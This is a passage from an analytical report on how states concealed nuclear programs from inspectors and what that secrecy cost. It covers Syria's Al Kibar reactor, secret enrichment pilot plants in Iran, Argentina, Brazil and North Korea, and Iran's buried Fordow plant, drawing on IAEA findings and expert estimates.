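Olmert refused to wait. Israel had to keep its discovery secret, because Syria could have defended the reactor if it had known that the disguise had failed. Elliott Abrams, one of Bush's advisers, told Makovsky that once Assad realized he had been caught, nothing would stop him from installing anti-aircraft weapons or putting a kindergarten near the site. Israel also wanted to strike before the reactor started, since bombing a running reactor could contaminate the Euphrates. Eight Israeli aircraft attacked just after midnight on September 6, about six months after the operation in Vienna.

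### Denials and demolition

Syria's news agency announced that Syrian air defenses had driven off Israeli planes and that the planes had dropped some ammunition in a deserted area. Three weeks later, Assad told the BBC that the target was an unused military building. In April 2008 he called it "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

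Meanwhile, workers cleared the site, often at night or under tarpaulins. They removed equipment, blew up the rest of the building on October 10 and covered the remains with earth. This deprived inspectors of most of the physical evidence, but the demolition also gave American analysts another look inside the building by exposing heavy concrete structures whose layout matched the photographs.

Many outside experts doubted that the building had been a reactor. Albright and Brannan identified the site from commercial satellite images in October 2007, but could say only that the tall building "may house a reactor" (*Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, 2007). NTI lists Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, among the skeptics. Some of the doubt came from the missing stack, cooling tower and power lines, so the disguise still misled people after the building was gone. Most of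 the skeptics stopped doubting when the United States released some of the photographs in April 2008.

Inspectors reached the site that June and took samples. They found particles of processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely, given the particles' shape and distribution. Syria also argued that the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but inspectors saw buried high-voltage equipment and working pumps that could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said the pumps supplied a water-treatment plant about 5 kilometers away. The IAEA found that they had not been connected to that plant until after the bombing.

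Syria did not let inspectors return to the site in the next three years. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and on June 9 its board referred Syria to the UN Security Council, as NEI Magazine reported. Satellite images alone could not settle the argument over the water. In 2015 the SIPRI paper contradicted the IAEA, interpreting the images as showing a pipeline from the treatment plant to the site as early as 2004.

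### What inspectors found after Assad fell

In 2024 the IAEA took samples at three other locations it suspected were linked to the reactor. Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new government promised the IAEA unrestricted access. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that one of the three locations contained many particles of processed natural uranium. An IAEA spokesman told the Associated Press that some of the particles were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide.

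In July 2026 the Syrian government told the IAEA about another undeclared site. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 tonnes of it already made into fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Syria had made the fuel in its own plant. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also saw a store of graphite linked to the reactor (Axios, 2026, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*).

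Digging at Al Kibar uncovered pipes and other cooling equipment that the IAEA called consistent with a reactor's. The agency confirmed that Syria was building one in its report of September 1, 2026, quoted in ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). The report also links one of the three other locations to "planned reprocessing activities", which suggests that Syria meant to separate the plutonium and strengthens the case that the reactor was for weapons. But the plans don't show that Syria finished a separation plant, and Grossi said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

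The uranium stayed hidden from inspectors for almost 19 years after the raid, until a new government told them where it was. The photographs from Vienna had exposed the reactor but not the fuel. In 2008 American officials would not say where Syria would have got its fuel, and they had low confidence that the program was for weapons, partly because they had not found the rest of it. Inspectors still have not said where the uranium came from. Britain's statement to the IAEA's board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), asked the agency to pursue that question.

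## Secret pilot plants followed by open expansion

Syria had to hide a whole reactor for about six years. Iran, Argentina, Brazil and North Korea instead developed uranium enrichment in secret and later ran larger plants in the open, saying they wanted the uranium for civilian uses such as reactor fuel. A few test machines fit into an ordinary workshop and use very little uranium, so they are easy to hide. A plant with thousands of machines is much harder to hide, but a state that has already tested its design has less need to hide it. Argentina, Brazil and North Korea chose when to reveal their work, while an exile group exposed Iran's.

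### Iran: from Kalaye Electric to Natanz

Iran decided in 1985 to develop gas centrifuges, and in 1987 it obtained drawings from the smuggling network that later also supplied Libya. Scientists worked first at a nuclear research center in Tehran and then, from about 1995, at Kalaye Electric ("electric goods"), a company owned by Iran's atomic energy organization. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005), Iran told inspectors that the site was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge components.

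The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) gives Iran's account of the early work. Iran bought about 2,000 components abroad but said that nobody had helped it assemble machines or trained its staff. Many machines crashed, which Iran blamed on poor components. It did not test a centrifuge with uranium gas until 1999, 14 years after the program began. A 2004 IAEA report with the same title adds that Iran fed uranium into up to 19 machines in 2002. Together, these tests used 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas and raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to at most 1.2%.

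Iran started building at Natanz in 2001, before it had finished testing at Kalaye. It planned a pilot plant with about 1,000 centrifuges and an underground commercial plant with more than 50,000. In July 2000 it had told the IAEA about another plant, at Esfahan, which would turn uranium ore concentrate into gas, but said the gas would go abroad for enrichment. Iran thus declared a large plant for an earlier step in making fuel while still hiding its work on enrichment.

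In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, revealed the site at Natanz. Iran acknowledged both enrichment plants to the IAEA in February 2003. By then it had installed the casings of just over 100 centrifuges. The exile group also identified Kalaye Electric that month.

Testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium violated Iran's safeguards agreement, though building an enrichment plant did not in itself, as the Arms Control Association explained. Iran therefore denied the tests and said it had developed its centrifuges from published research and computer simulations. The IAEA's centrifuge experts doubted this. Judging by other countries' experience, they did not think Iran could have got as far as it had at Natanz without testing machines on uranium gas, so the large plant was itself evidence that a secret test site had existed.

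Inspectors wanted to wipe surfaces at Kalaye to check for uranium particles. In March 2003 Iran kept them out of one building, saying it had no keys, and it refused to allow samples until August. By then it had removed equipment and moved internal walls. The inspectors still found particles of both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Iran said they had come in on imported centrifuge parts. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the first traces appeared to match uranium from Pakistani plants, though inspectors later found particles enriched to 36% that did not. So the highly enriched particles did not prove that Iran had enriched uranium to that level, but they helped to expose its suppliers. Iran had previously said that the missing 1.9 kilograms of gas had leaked from its containers, but in October it admitted the tests.

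Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003, after it had nearly finished linking 164 centrifuges in the pilot plant. According to Albright (2007), it decided in early 2006 to stop applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)* dates the start of the commercial plant to February 2007. By August 2013 Iran had installed 15,416 centrifuges there, about 800 times as many as it had secretly tested at Kalaye, and of the same basic type. The plant had produced about 9,700 kilograms of low-enriched uranium while under inspection.

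### Argentina's announcement of 1983

Argentina began its secret enrichment project in 1978, after the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors. The United States stopped mainly because Argentina would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear work. Argentina had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not have to declare an enrichment plant that it built itself.

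Argentina's scientists chose gaseous diffusion because they thought local industry could make the compressors, whereas centrifuges were beyond their skills in mechanical design. They planned to start with a cascade of up to 20 stages and then build a plant with a capacity of 2,000 to 20,000 separative work units a year. INVAP, a company owned jointly by the atomic energy commission and a provincial government, built a small pilot plant in the Bariloche area and then a larger one at Pilcaniyeu, about 60 kilometers from the town. According to the CIA's *Argentina* (1985), INVAP used dummy companies to buy some of the equipment in Western Europe.

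American intelligence learned in 1981 of a "secret nuclear facility" at Pilcaniyeu, according to the National Security Archive's *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*. But it does not seem to have known what the site was for. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) called Argentina's announcement a surprise and said the agency did not know how the country had acquired the technology.

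Carlos Castro Madero, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission, made that announcement on November 18, 1983. Six days later Argentina showed the pilot plant to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA. The military government was about to hand power to Raúl Alfonsín, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons research and whose advisers wanted to give nuclear energy a lower priority. The CIA believed that Argentina's nuclear officials had timed the news to persuade Alfonsín to keep funding their work. Before the announcement, President Reynaldo Bignone wrote to Brazil's president that Argentina had succeeded "without any external assistance", which was an exaggeration if INVAP had bought equipment in Europe. Brazil publicly congratulated Argentina, though the CIA expected the news to worry some Brazilian officials.

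The full plant was to have 1,840 stages and produce 500 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium a year. The CIA calculated that this would take 15,000 to 20,000 separative work units, enough to make three or four significant quantities of weapons uranium. To reach 90%, Argentina would have had to add about 700 stages or run uranium through the plant repeatedly. The CIA had no evidence that Argentina intended to make weapons. The plant needed only about 9.5 megawatts of power. A country that needs little enriched uranium can build a diffusion plant much smaller than the enormous ones the great powers built, which gave diffusion plants a reputation for being impossible to hide.

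The expansion went badly. In 1985 the CIA predicted that leaks, vibration and budget cuts would delay full operation until 1987 or 1988. The plant stopped in 1989 according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina inaugurates enrichment plant* (2015), or in 1996 according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Argentina halts operations of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment facility* (2018). Argentina reopened it in 2015 and had suspended it again by 2018. The panel calls the plant's technology "extremely inefficient" by current standards. Argentina's secret work did teach it things that carried over to the larger plant, but they concerned an outdated method.

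### Brazil's parallel program

Brazil's armed forces ran a secret "Parallel Program" alongside the country's official nuclear program. The navy developed centrifuges, the army studied reactors suitable for making plutonium, and the air force worked on laser enrichment and reportedly on weapons design. Only the navy succeeded, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program*, an encyclopedia article, dates the navy's project to 1979 and says secret accounts helped pay for it.

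The navy's team at a research institute in São Paulo built its first centrifuge in 1981 and had nine by 1984, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*. Brazil announced in September 1987 that it could enrich uranium, and a cable in the Wilson Center's archive shows that it sent an ambassador to tell Argentina. In 1988 it opened a pilot plant at Aramar, in São Paulo state, to enrich uranium to no more than 5% for research and submarine reactors. Brazil could hardly have built that plant in a year, so it must have begun the larger stage before the announcement, as Iran did at Natanz.

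Accounts differ on what Brazil had achieved by 1987. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports several kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2%, while RANE's *Brazil's First Steps Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2004) says that President José Sarney acknowledged enriching uranium to 20% in the laboratory. A source interviewed for a Wilson Center publication called the announcement a bluff and said that Brazil's only enriched uranium then had come from China. That is one person's claim, and nine working centrifuges could have produced a few kilograms at 1.2%, which requires only one or two separative work units. But the dispute shows that when a government announces its progress voluntarily, it decides what to claim, and outsiders may have no way to check it.

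### North Korea's centrifuge hall

On November 12, 2010, North Korea showed a uranium enrichment plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and two colleagues from Stanford University. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) reported that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges. His hosts said it was already making low-enriched uranium for a small power reactor, which was in the early stages of construction. Hecker had expected "a few small cascades" (quoted in the Deccan Herald). In a later article, Hecker (2010) wrote that the plant's size and sophistication had stunned him, though the admission itself had not surprised him.

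North Korea arranged this disclosure. Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, heard about the plant when he visited Yongbyon earlier that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, he told officials in Pyongyang that nobody would believe the plant was peaceful unless North Korea let inspectors, or at least Hecker, see it.

The hidden stage must have been much longer and larger than anything North Korea displayed. In slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Hecker argues that the equipment had probably taken decades of research, purchasing and training, and that North Korea had likely built and tested it somewhere other than Yongbyon. Khan supplied about two dozen centrifuges around 2000 and trained North Korean specialists. Nobody outside the country has published how many centrifuges North Korea ran between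 then and 2010. Of the four countries, North Korea fits the pattern least, because it finished an industrial plant in secret and revealed it afterward.

Since then North Korea has enlarged its enrichment program without hiding the buildings. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, described "a very serious increase" in its capacity to make nuclear weapons, according to BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026). The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that by September the IAEA had concluded that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades and that an enlarged annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had started operating. If each cascade had 164 centrifuges, like Iran's first one at Natanz, the new building would hold about 4,600, more than twice as many as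 Hecker saw.

North Korea began another extension to the original plant in mid-September 2026 and had finished the outside by late October, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The IAEA confirmed findings that Zwirko's news service had published in September, according to his *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026). In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that the North was running four enrichment plants every day. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so outsiders can see only the buildings and whatever state media choose to photograph, and have to estimate the rest.

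| Country | Hidden stage | Open stage | Timing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Up to 19 centrifuges at Kalaye Electric in 2002 | 15,416 centrifuges installed at Natanz by August 2013 | Secret for 17 years; large plant began operating five years after the last secret tests | Forced |
| Argentina | Small pilot plant, planned to start with up to 20 stages | Plant designed for 1,840 stages | Secret for five years; the CIA expected full operation four or five years after that | Chosen |
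| Brazil | Nine centrifuges in 1984 | First module of an industrial-scale plant at Aramar | Secret for about eight years; Aramar opened one year after the announcement | Chosen |
| North Korea | Unknown; about two dozen centrifuges from Khan around 2000 | 2,000 centrifuges in 2010, with more halls by 2026 | About ten years from Khan's delivery to disclosure | Chosen |

### Why secrecy is cheapest at the start

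Iran's use of uranium shows how quickly a program gets harder to hide as it grows. All the tests at Kalaye used less than two kilograms of uranium gas, an amount small enough for Iran to blame on a leak, although inspectors doubted the story. Iran designed the Esfahan plant to make 200 tonnes of gas a year, and no leak could explain a discrepancy on that scale. More machines also require more imported parts, workers and floor space. The process buildings at Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant cover 30,000 square meters, according to *Complejo Tecnológico Pilcaniyeu*, a brochure from the country's atomic energy commission, CNEA.

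The two Iranian sites also stayed secret for very different lengths of time. Kalaye Electric was the center of the program for more than five years before anyone named it publicly, while the exile group revealed Natanz less than two years after construction began. The difference is in the direction one would expect, but two sites are a small sample, and foreign intelligence services may have known about either one earlier.

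Knowledge gained at a pilot plant can be used elsewhere. By 2002 Iran could make every part of its centrifuges and had learned from years of crashes. It lost little when it dismantled the test equipment at Kalaye at the end of that year, because it had moved its research and assembly to Natanz. Iran had developed its uranium chemistry in much the same way. It ran unreported experiments on kilograms of material between 1981 and 1993, and then built the declared plant at Esfahan. Libya and Iraq, by contrast, spent heavily on large secret plants before they had learned to run small ones.

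Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot plant would cost $10 million if built openly, and the full plant $490 million. If secrecy triples the cost of the pilot plant but the state builds the full plant in the open, the total rises from $500 million to $520 million, a concealment premium of 4%. Hiding both plants at three times the open cost would bring the total to $1.5 billion. None of the four countries has published the accounts needed for a real calculation. But the premium for the whole program will be small whenever the hidden part is a small share of the spending, even if secrecy makes that part very inefficient. Small secret AI training runs would offer the same saving only if their lessons carried over to large ones.

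Secrecy can cause much longer delays. Iran took 14 years to test its first centrifuge with uranium, partly because it had bought poor components from smugglers and had no one to show it how to assemble them. It was also at war with Iraq for the first three of those years, and it might have had trouble buying centrifuges even openly. Argentina announced its success after five years, helped by skilled people from an open nuclear industry that the CIA considered one of the best in the developing world. A secret pilot plant probably causes the least delay in a country with a large civilian nuclear program.

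Secrecy is also especially useful in the early years, when foreign suppliers can still stop a program by refusing to sell to it. In 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had kept quiet partly because it feared that sanctions would expand. Once a country can make its own machines, it is less vulnerable to such refusals and may gain more from publicity. Argentina's nuclear officials hoped to win prestige, protect their budget and sell enriched uranium abroad, all of which required them to acknowledge the plant publicly.

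### What openness cost

Expansion in the open exposed Iran to pressure that Kalaye Electric had escaped. Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany. By November 2011 the IAEA's board had adopted ten resolutions on Iran's safeguards, according to the IAEA (2011), and the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to comply. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018, and from April 2021 Iran enriched uranium at Natanz to 60%.

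Iran's enemies also knew exactly where the Natanz plant was. In June 2025 Israel attacked it, and American aircraft dropped at least one very large penetrating bomb on its underground halls. The IAEA (2025) reported that November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites in Iran but had not resumed full inspections. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) was responding to new strikes on the country. These losses should be counted against what Iran gained by expanding in the open, although secrecy had not protected Syria's reactor from bombs either.

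In South America, restraint followed disclosure. The CIA expected Argentina's announcement to make nuclear trade with the United States and Canada difficult or impossible, since both required customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Alfonsín's government cut the nuclear budget. Brazil renounced its secret program in 1990, and by 1995 the two countries had accepted bilateral arrangements, whose history Dunlap's dissertation covers. Brazil later opened a larger enrichment plant, which its government described as purely commercial (*Brazil Announces Expanded Uranium Enrichment Program*). It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from disclosure, because both countries also replaced military rule with elected governments, but neither could easily have reassured the other about a plant it kept secret.

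North Korea has faced milder consequences for expanding openly, at least in terms of inspections. By 2010 it had already tested nuclear weapons, was already under sanctions, and was not under inspection. Its expansion violates UN Security Council resolutions, but they have not stopped construction. A country without nuclear weapons could not count on the same treatment.

A government that wants a bomb may still need a secret plant after it has built an open one. Iran declared that Natanz would enrich uranium to no more than 5%. The plant gave Iran trained staff, thousands of machines and a stock of partly enriched uranium, but IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed if Iran had started making weapons uranium there. That may be why Iran was also secretly building a smaller plant under a mountain at Fordow while Natanz was growing under inspection.

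## Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran kept it secret until September 21, 2009, when it declared the plant to the IAEA. Three Western leaders announced it publicly four days later. Unlike the false walls around Syria's reactor, which served only as disguise, the tunnels also protect the plant from bombs, so it is hard to say how much of Fordow's cost was for secrecy.

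### The plant inside the mountain

The site is about 20 kilometers north of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Cotovio and Lendon's CNN report, *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*, puts the main halls an estimated 80 to 90 meters underground. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, gives the original capacity as 2,976 centrifuges in 16 cascades, split between two halls. That is about 6% of the 50,000 or more that Iran planned for Natanz.

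When IAEA inspectors first visited Fordow in late October 2009, the plant was at an advanced stage of construction, with much of the piping and cabling in place but no centrifuges. According to the IAEA, Iran said that some of the equipment had come from Natanz, which would also assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment. Fordow could therefore do without some workshops of its own, which must have saved money.

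### When the work began

Iran and its critics date the start of work as much as five years apart.

| Date | Source | What started then |
|---|---|---|
| As early as 2002 | Documents from Iran's nuclear archive | An enrichment plant for the weapons program |
| 2002–2004, then from 2006 | Satellite images bought by the IAEA | Construction of some kind at the site |
| 2006 | Several IAEA member states | Design work on the enrichment plant |
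| Second half of 2007 | Iran | Conversion of an existing military tunnel |

Some of these dates are compatible, because work on the tunnel could have begun before work on the enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran* (Brannan 2009) that the site had begun as an ordinary military tunnel, one of many in the country, and that Iran's atomic energy organization took it over some time after March 2005. After later imagery work, the institute dated the start of enrichment-related construction to between June 2006 and June 2007. Iranian officials also said the tunnel had not been designed for enrichment, according to a diplomat quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. As evidence, they said they had needed to change the number of centrifuges in each cascade to fit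 the space.

The institute changed its mind after Israeli agents took a large collection of documents from Iran in early 2018. Albright, Pabian and Stricker report in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* that the collection includes a photograph of the plant's support buildings, taken in 2004 or earlier, and tunnel plans that line up with the entrances at Fordow. The site appears in the documents as Al Ghadir, under the Amad Plan, a program of the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. After Iran reorganized that program in 2003, the military handed the site to the atomic energy organization.

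Israel supplied the documents and had an interest in what they showed. An Iranian deputy foreign minister called Israel's revelations "childish", while the American secretary of state said the papers were authentic. The match between the tunnel plans and the entrances is better evidence than either statement, because independent analysts could check it against satellite images. The early date is probably right, but that does not prove Iran worked on the plant continuously from 2002.

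Whether Iran decided to build Fordow in 2006 or 2007 mattered legally. In 2003 Iran had agreed to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. In March 2007 it stopped honoring that rule and went back to an older one, which required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran could claim to have declared Fordow early if it made the decision in the second half of 2007, but if it did so in 2006, it broke a rule it accepted at the time. The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the newer rule on its own and had broken it in either case. The U.S. government added that the UN Security Council had been ordering Iran since 2006 to suspend all enrichment work.

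### How Western intelligence found it

After Natanz was exposed in 2002, Western intelligence agencies assumed that Iran would build a second plant, TIME reported. In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain at Fordow, according to Ghosh in *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Syria had left its reactor undefended to avoid drawing such attention.

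American intelligence knew the mountain mattered before it knew what was inside. Leon Panetta heard about the site in January 2009, shortly before he became director of the CIA, and the agency then spent months collecting better intelligence, partly through covert operations. It did not reach high confidence that the site was a secret nuclear facility until that year. British and French intelligence agreed over the summer, according to the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*.

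American officials said afterward that they had known of the facility for several years, but for most of that time they had probably known only of a suspicious tunnel. IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) reports that the main American intelligence estimate of 2007 mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site, although the mountain was already under satellite surveillance. IPS, a news agency, took this omission as support for Iran's account that it began the plant in response to American threats. The omission is weak evidence for that, because analysts could have been looking at an enrichment plant without recognizing it.

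The tunnels hid the work inside, and Iran also protected the secret by limiting who knew about it. According to U.S. government talking points, only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organization knew of the site, even though the organization managed it. Foreign governments still obtained the design, and by October several had given the IAEA extensive details that matched what inspectors found.

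The United States, Britain and France had planned to reveal the plant early in any talks with Iran. They changed the timing because Iran found out that others knew about the plant, though American officials did not explain how Iran found out. Iran wrote to the IAEA on September 21 that it had decided to build a new pilot plant. On September 25 Presidents Barack Obama and Nicolas Sarkozy and Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced the discovery at a summit in Pittsburgh. According to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, Iran's letter led them to release more detail than they otherwise would have. The plant was then at least a few months from being able to run.

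### The dispute over its purpose

Obama said that the plant's size and layout did not fit a peaceful program. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Iran's own nuclear chief had said in 2007 the country needed 50,000 to make useful amounts of fuel for one or two power stations.

Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists agreed that the plant was far too small to make power-reactor fuel, but argued that it was also too small to be very useful for weapons. Most estimates of an Iranian centrifuge's output relied on anonymous officials or on comparisons with Pakistani and European machines. Oelrich and Barzashka instead used IAEA records of how much uranium went into and came out of Natanz. They calculated in Nuclear Engineering International that each machine did about 0.44 separative work units a year, a third or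 less of what others had assumed.

At that rate, 3,000 centrifuges would do about 1,320 units of work a year. Making a significant quantity of weapons uranium takes roughly 4,500 units starting from natural uranium, so Fordow would need about 3.4 years to make one. It would need close to a century to make a year's fuel for an ordinary power reactor. The plant could make a significant quantity in a year if it started from uranium already enriched for reactors, but Iran would have had to take that from Natanz, where inspectors would almost certainly have noticed. Oelrich and Barzashka concluded that Fordow made sense only as one of several such plants. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow*, Oelrich suggested that it might have been the only one discovered.

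In *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* (2009), David Albright and Paul Brannan thought that this underrated the plant. The IAEA's count of machines at Natanz included some that were broken or idle, they pointed out, which lowered the average output per machine. They thought 0.6 to 0.7 units per machine was a cautious figure and that 1.0 to 1.5 was reasonable for new machines. Fordow could make 12 to 14 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium on the cautious figure, and 20 to 30 kilograms on the higher one. American officials had said the plant was the right size for "a bomb or two a year".

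Centrifuge performance explains only part of this disagreement. Albright and Brannan also assumed that Iran would accept more waste to save work, and that one bomb would need 15 to 25 kilograms. Under those assumptions, but with Oelrich and Barzashka's figure for each machine, Fordow would make about 9 kilograms a year, and the 15 kilograms for a bomb would take about 20 months instead of 3.4 years. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) estimated two years for the first bomb and ten for an arsenal of five. At the performance of 2009, the plant was therefore a slow but not useless route to an arsenal.

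The archive suggests a better explanation for Fordow's size. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran designed the plant to start with uranium already enriched to about 3% elsewhere, and expected it to produce enough for one or two weapons a year. Starting with enriched uranium roughly triples what a given number of centrifuges can produce. The plan dates from about 2002, when Natanz was either still secret or had only just been exposed, and two undeclared plants could have worked together. Once inspectors were measuring the uranium at Natanz, Fordow no longer had a secret supply, and the objection that Oelrich and Barzashka raised in 2009 became serious.

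Iran's intentions by 2009 are less certain because the archive has nothing on the plant after 2003. Albright and his colleagues rely on what inspectors saw in October 2009. One hall had piping consistent with Iran's declaration. In the other, workers were removing the pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the space where uranium would enter the machines. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed larger equipment. Several inspectors suspected that Iran was removing evidence that the hall was meant for making weapons-grade uranium. Albright and his colleagues find this explanation the most convincing but acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it and not everyone accepts it.

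Within days of Oelrich and Barzashka's article, Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants, which seemed to confirm the idea of a network. Those plants have not appeared, and by June 2026 the IAEA listed only four declared enrichment plants in Iran, two of them at Natanz.

### Hiding and hardening

In a letter of October 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building Fordow underground because threats of attack had grown and Natanz was among the targets. It wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" that could keep operating if Natanz were bombed. This explanation was self-serving, but the strikes of 2025 showed that the danger was real.

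A backup plant can discourage an attack only if the enemy knows about it. Barzashka and Oelrich mention an Iranian argument that a plant too deep to bomb would discourage an attack on Natanz, because the attack would no longer stop Iran from enriching uranium. Secrecy fits better with a plan to keep enriching after an attack that Iran could not prevent, or to make uranium for weapons unobserved. American officials believed Iran planned to make uranium for weapons. In the White House's *U.S. Background Briefing on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), one of them called the plant "very heavily disguised" and said Iran had begun it intending to keep it secret.

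Some of Iran's choices helped with only one of the two aims, and one worked against the other.

| Choice | Effect on hiding | Effect on surviving an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels 80 to 90 meters down | Covered the halls but not the digging | Put the halls out of reach of Israel's bombs |
| Anti-aircraft battery | Drew the CIA's attention | Made an air raid more dangerous |
| Not declaring the plant | Kept inspectors away until 2009 | Kept the plant off target lists while the secret held |
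| Camouflaging a ventilation shaft, some time after 2009 | Came too late to hide the plant | Made a weak point harder to aim at |

Iran's actions after Fordow was exposed are the best guide to how much it had spent on secrecy. If it had dug so deep mainly to avoid notice, it would have had little reason to keep paying for depth once everyone knew about the site. But it finished Fordow and ran it under inspection, and in 2020 it announced that it would build a centrifuge assembly plant inside another mountain, near Natanz, which analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Most of the cost of excavating Fordow was therefore for hardening the plant against attack, and if Iran did take over an existing tunnel, part of that cost was for neither hardening nor secrecy. Secrecy itself probably added only the small expense of guarding the information, working with a small circle of people and refitting a hall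 in a hurry.

But Iran's need for hardening depended partly on what it was hiding. Barzashka and Oelrich observe that nobody was threatening Natanz over its civilian uses. They think Iran could have reduced the risk of an attack more by being open with the IAEA than by burying and scattering its plants. A state that wants to keep the option of a bomb has to pay for protection that an ordinary producer of reactor fuel would not need, and Iran would have paid for it even at a plant it had declared on the first day.

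### What it costs to go underground

Iran has not published the cost of Fordow. Barzashka and Oelrich say only that small, scattered and hardened plants cost more than one large one, and they compare the extra expense to insurance.

Burying a plant creates burdens beyond digging. People and machines underground need fresh air, so the builders have to sink shafts, and each shaft gives an enemy an opening to attack. Power and cooling have to come from outside. At Fordow, inspectors saw a utilities building with transformers and water chillers. Gas centrifuges use so little electricity that supplying power and cooling was a modest burden. It would be much heavier for a plant that used calutrons or for an underground data center, since both turn nearly all their power into heat.

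A buried plant is also hard to enlarge. At Natanz, Iran could add thousands of centrifuges to halls it had already built, but adding floor space at Fordow meant cutting more rock. Iran partly got around this limit in 2021, when it began installing the IR-6, a more advanced centrifuge that could enrich more uranium in the same space.

Two much larger underground projects give some idea of how much time burial adds. The Soviet Union put the three plutonium reactors of Krasnoyarsk-26, a closed city in Siberia, inside a mountain beside the Yenisei River. China began Project 816, a plutonium plant inside a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing, in 1967. Some 60,000 soldiers worked on it, and China had spent about 740 million yuan by the time it stopped the project in 1984. The plant never made any plutonium. Both countries also built plutonium reactors above ground at about the same time.

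| Site | Location of reactors | Start of project | First reactor running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsk-7, Soviet Union | Above ground | 1949 | 1955 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26, Soviet Union | Inside a mountain | 1950 | 1958 |
| Guangyuan, China | Above ground | 1969 | 1973 |
| Project 816, China | Inside a mountain | 1967 | Never |

The Soviet comparison suggests a delay of about two years. The Chinese one looks far worse, but China gave up Project 816 partly because its fear of war with the Soviet Union had faded and it already had other sources of plutonium. The cases are too few and too different for the table to show more than that building underground is slow. The 740 million yuan figure covers the whole project, not just the added cost of digging.

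The Soviet Union and China built Krasnoyarsk-26 and Project 816 inside mountains mainly because they feared bombing. Both kept the locations secret, but neither was trying to hide that it had a nuclear weapons program, and each had tested a bomb before starting construction. Some states evidently think building deep underground is worth paying for even when they have no treaty violation to conceal, while others, such as Iraq in the 1980s, decide it is not.

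### From isotope research to 60% enrichment

Fordow began enriching uranium in 2011, as Iran had told the IAEA it would, so exposure does not seem to have delayed the plant much. The 2015 nuclear deal banned enrichment there for 15 years. Iran could keep 1,044 of its basic centrifuges at the site, about a third of them to produce stable (non-radioactive) isotopes and the rest idle. American and allied negotiators had tried and failed to persuade Iran to close the plant.

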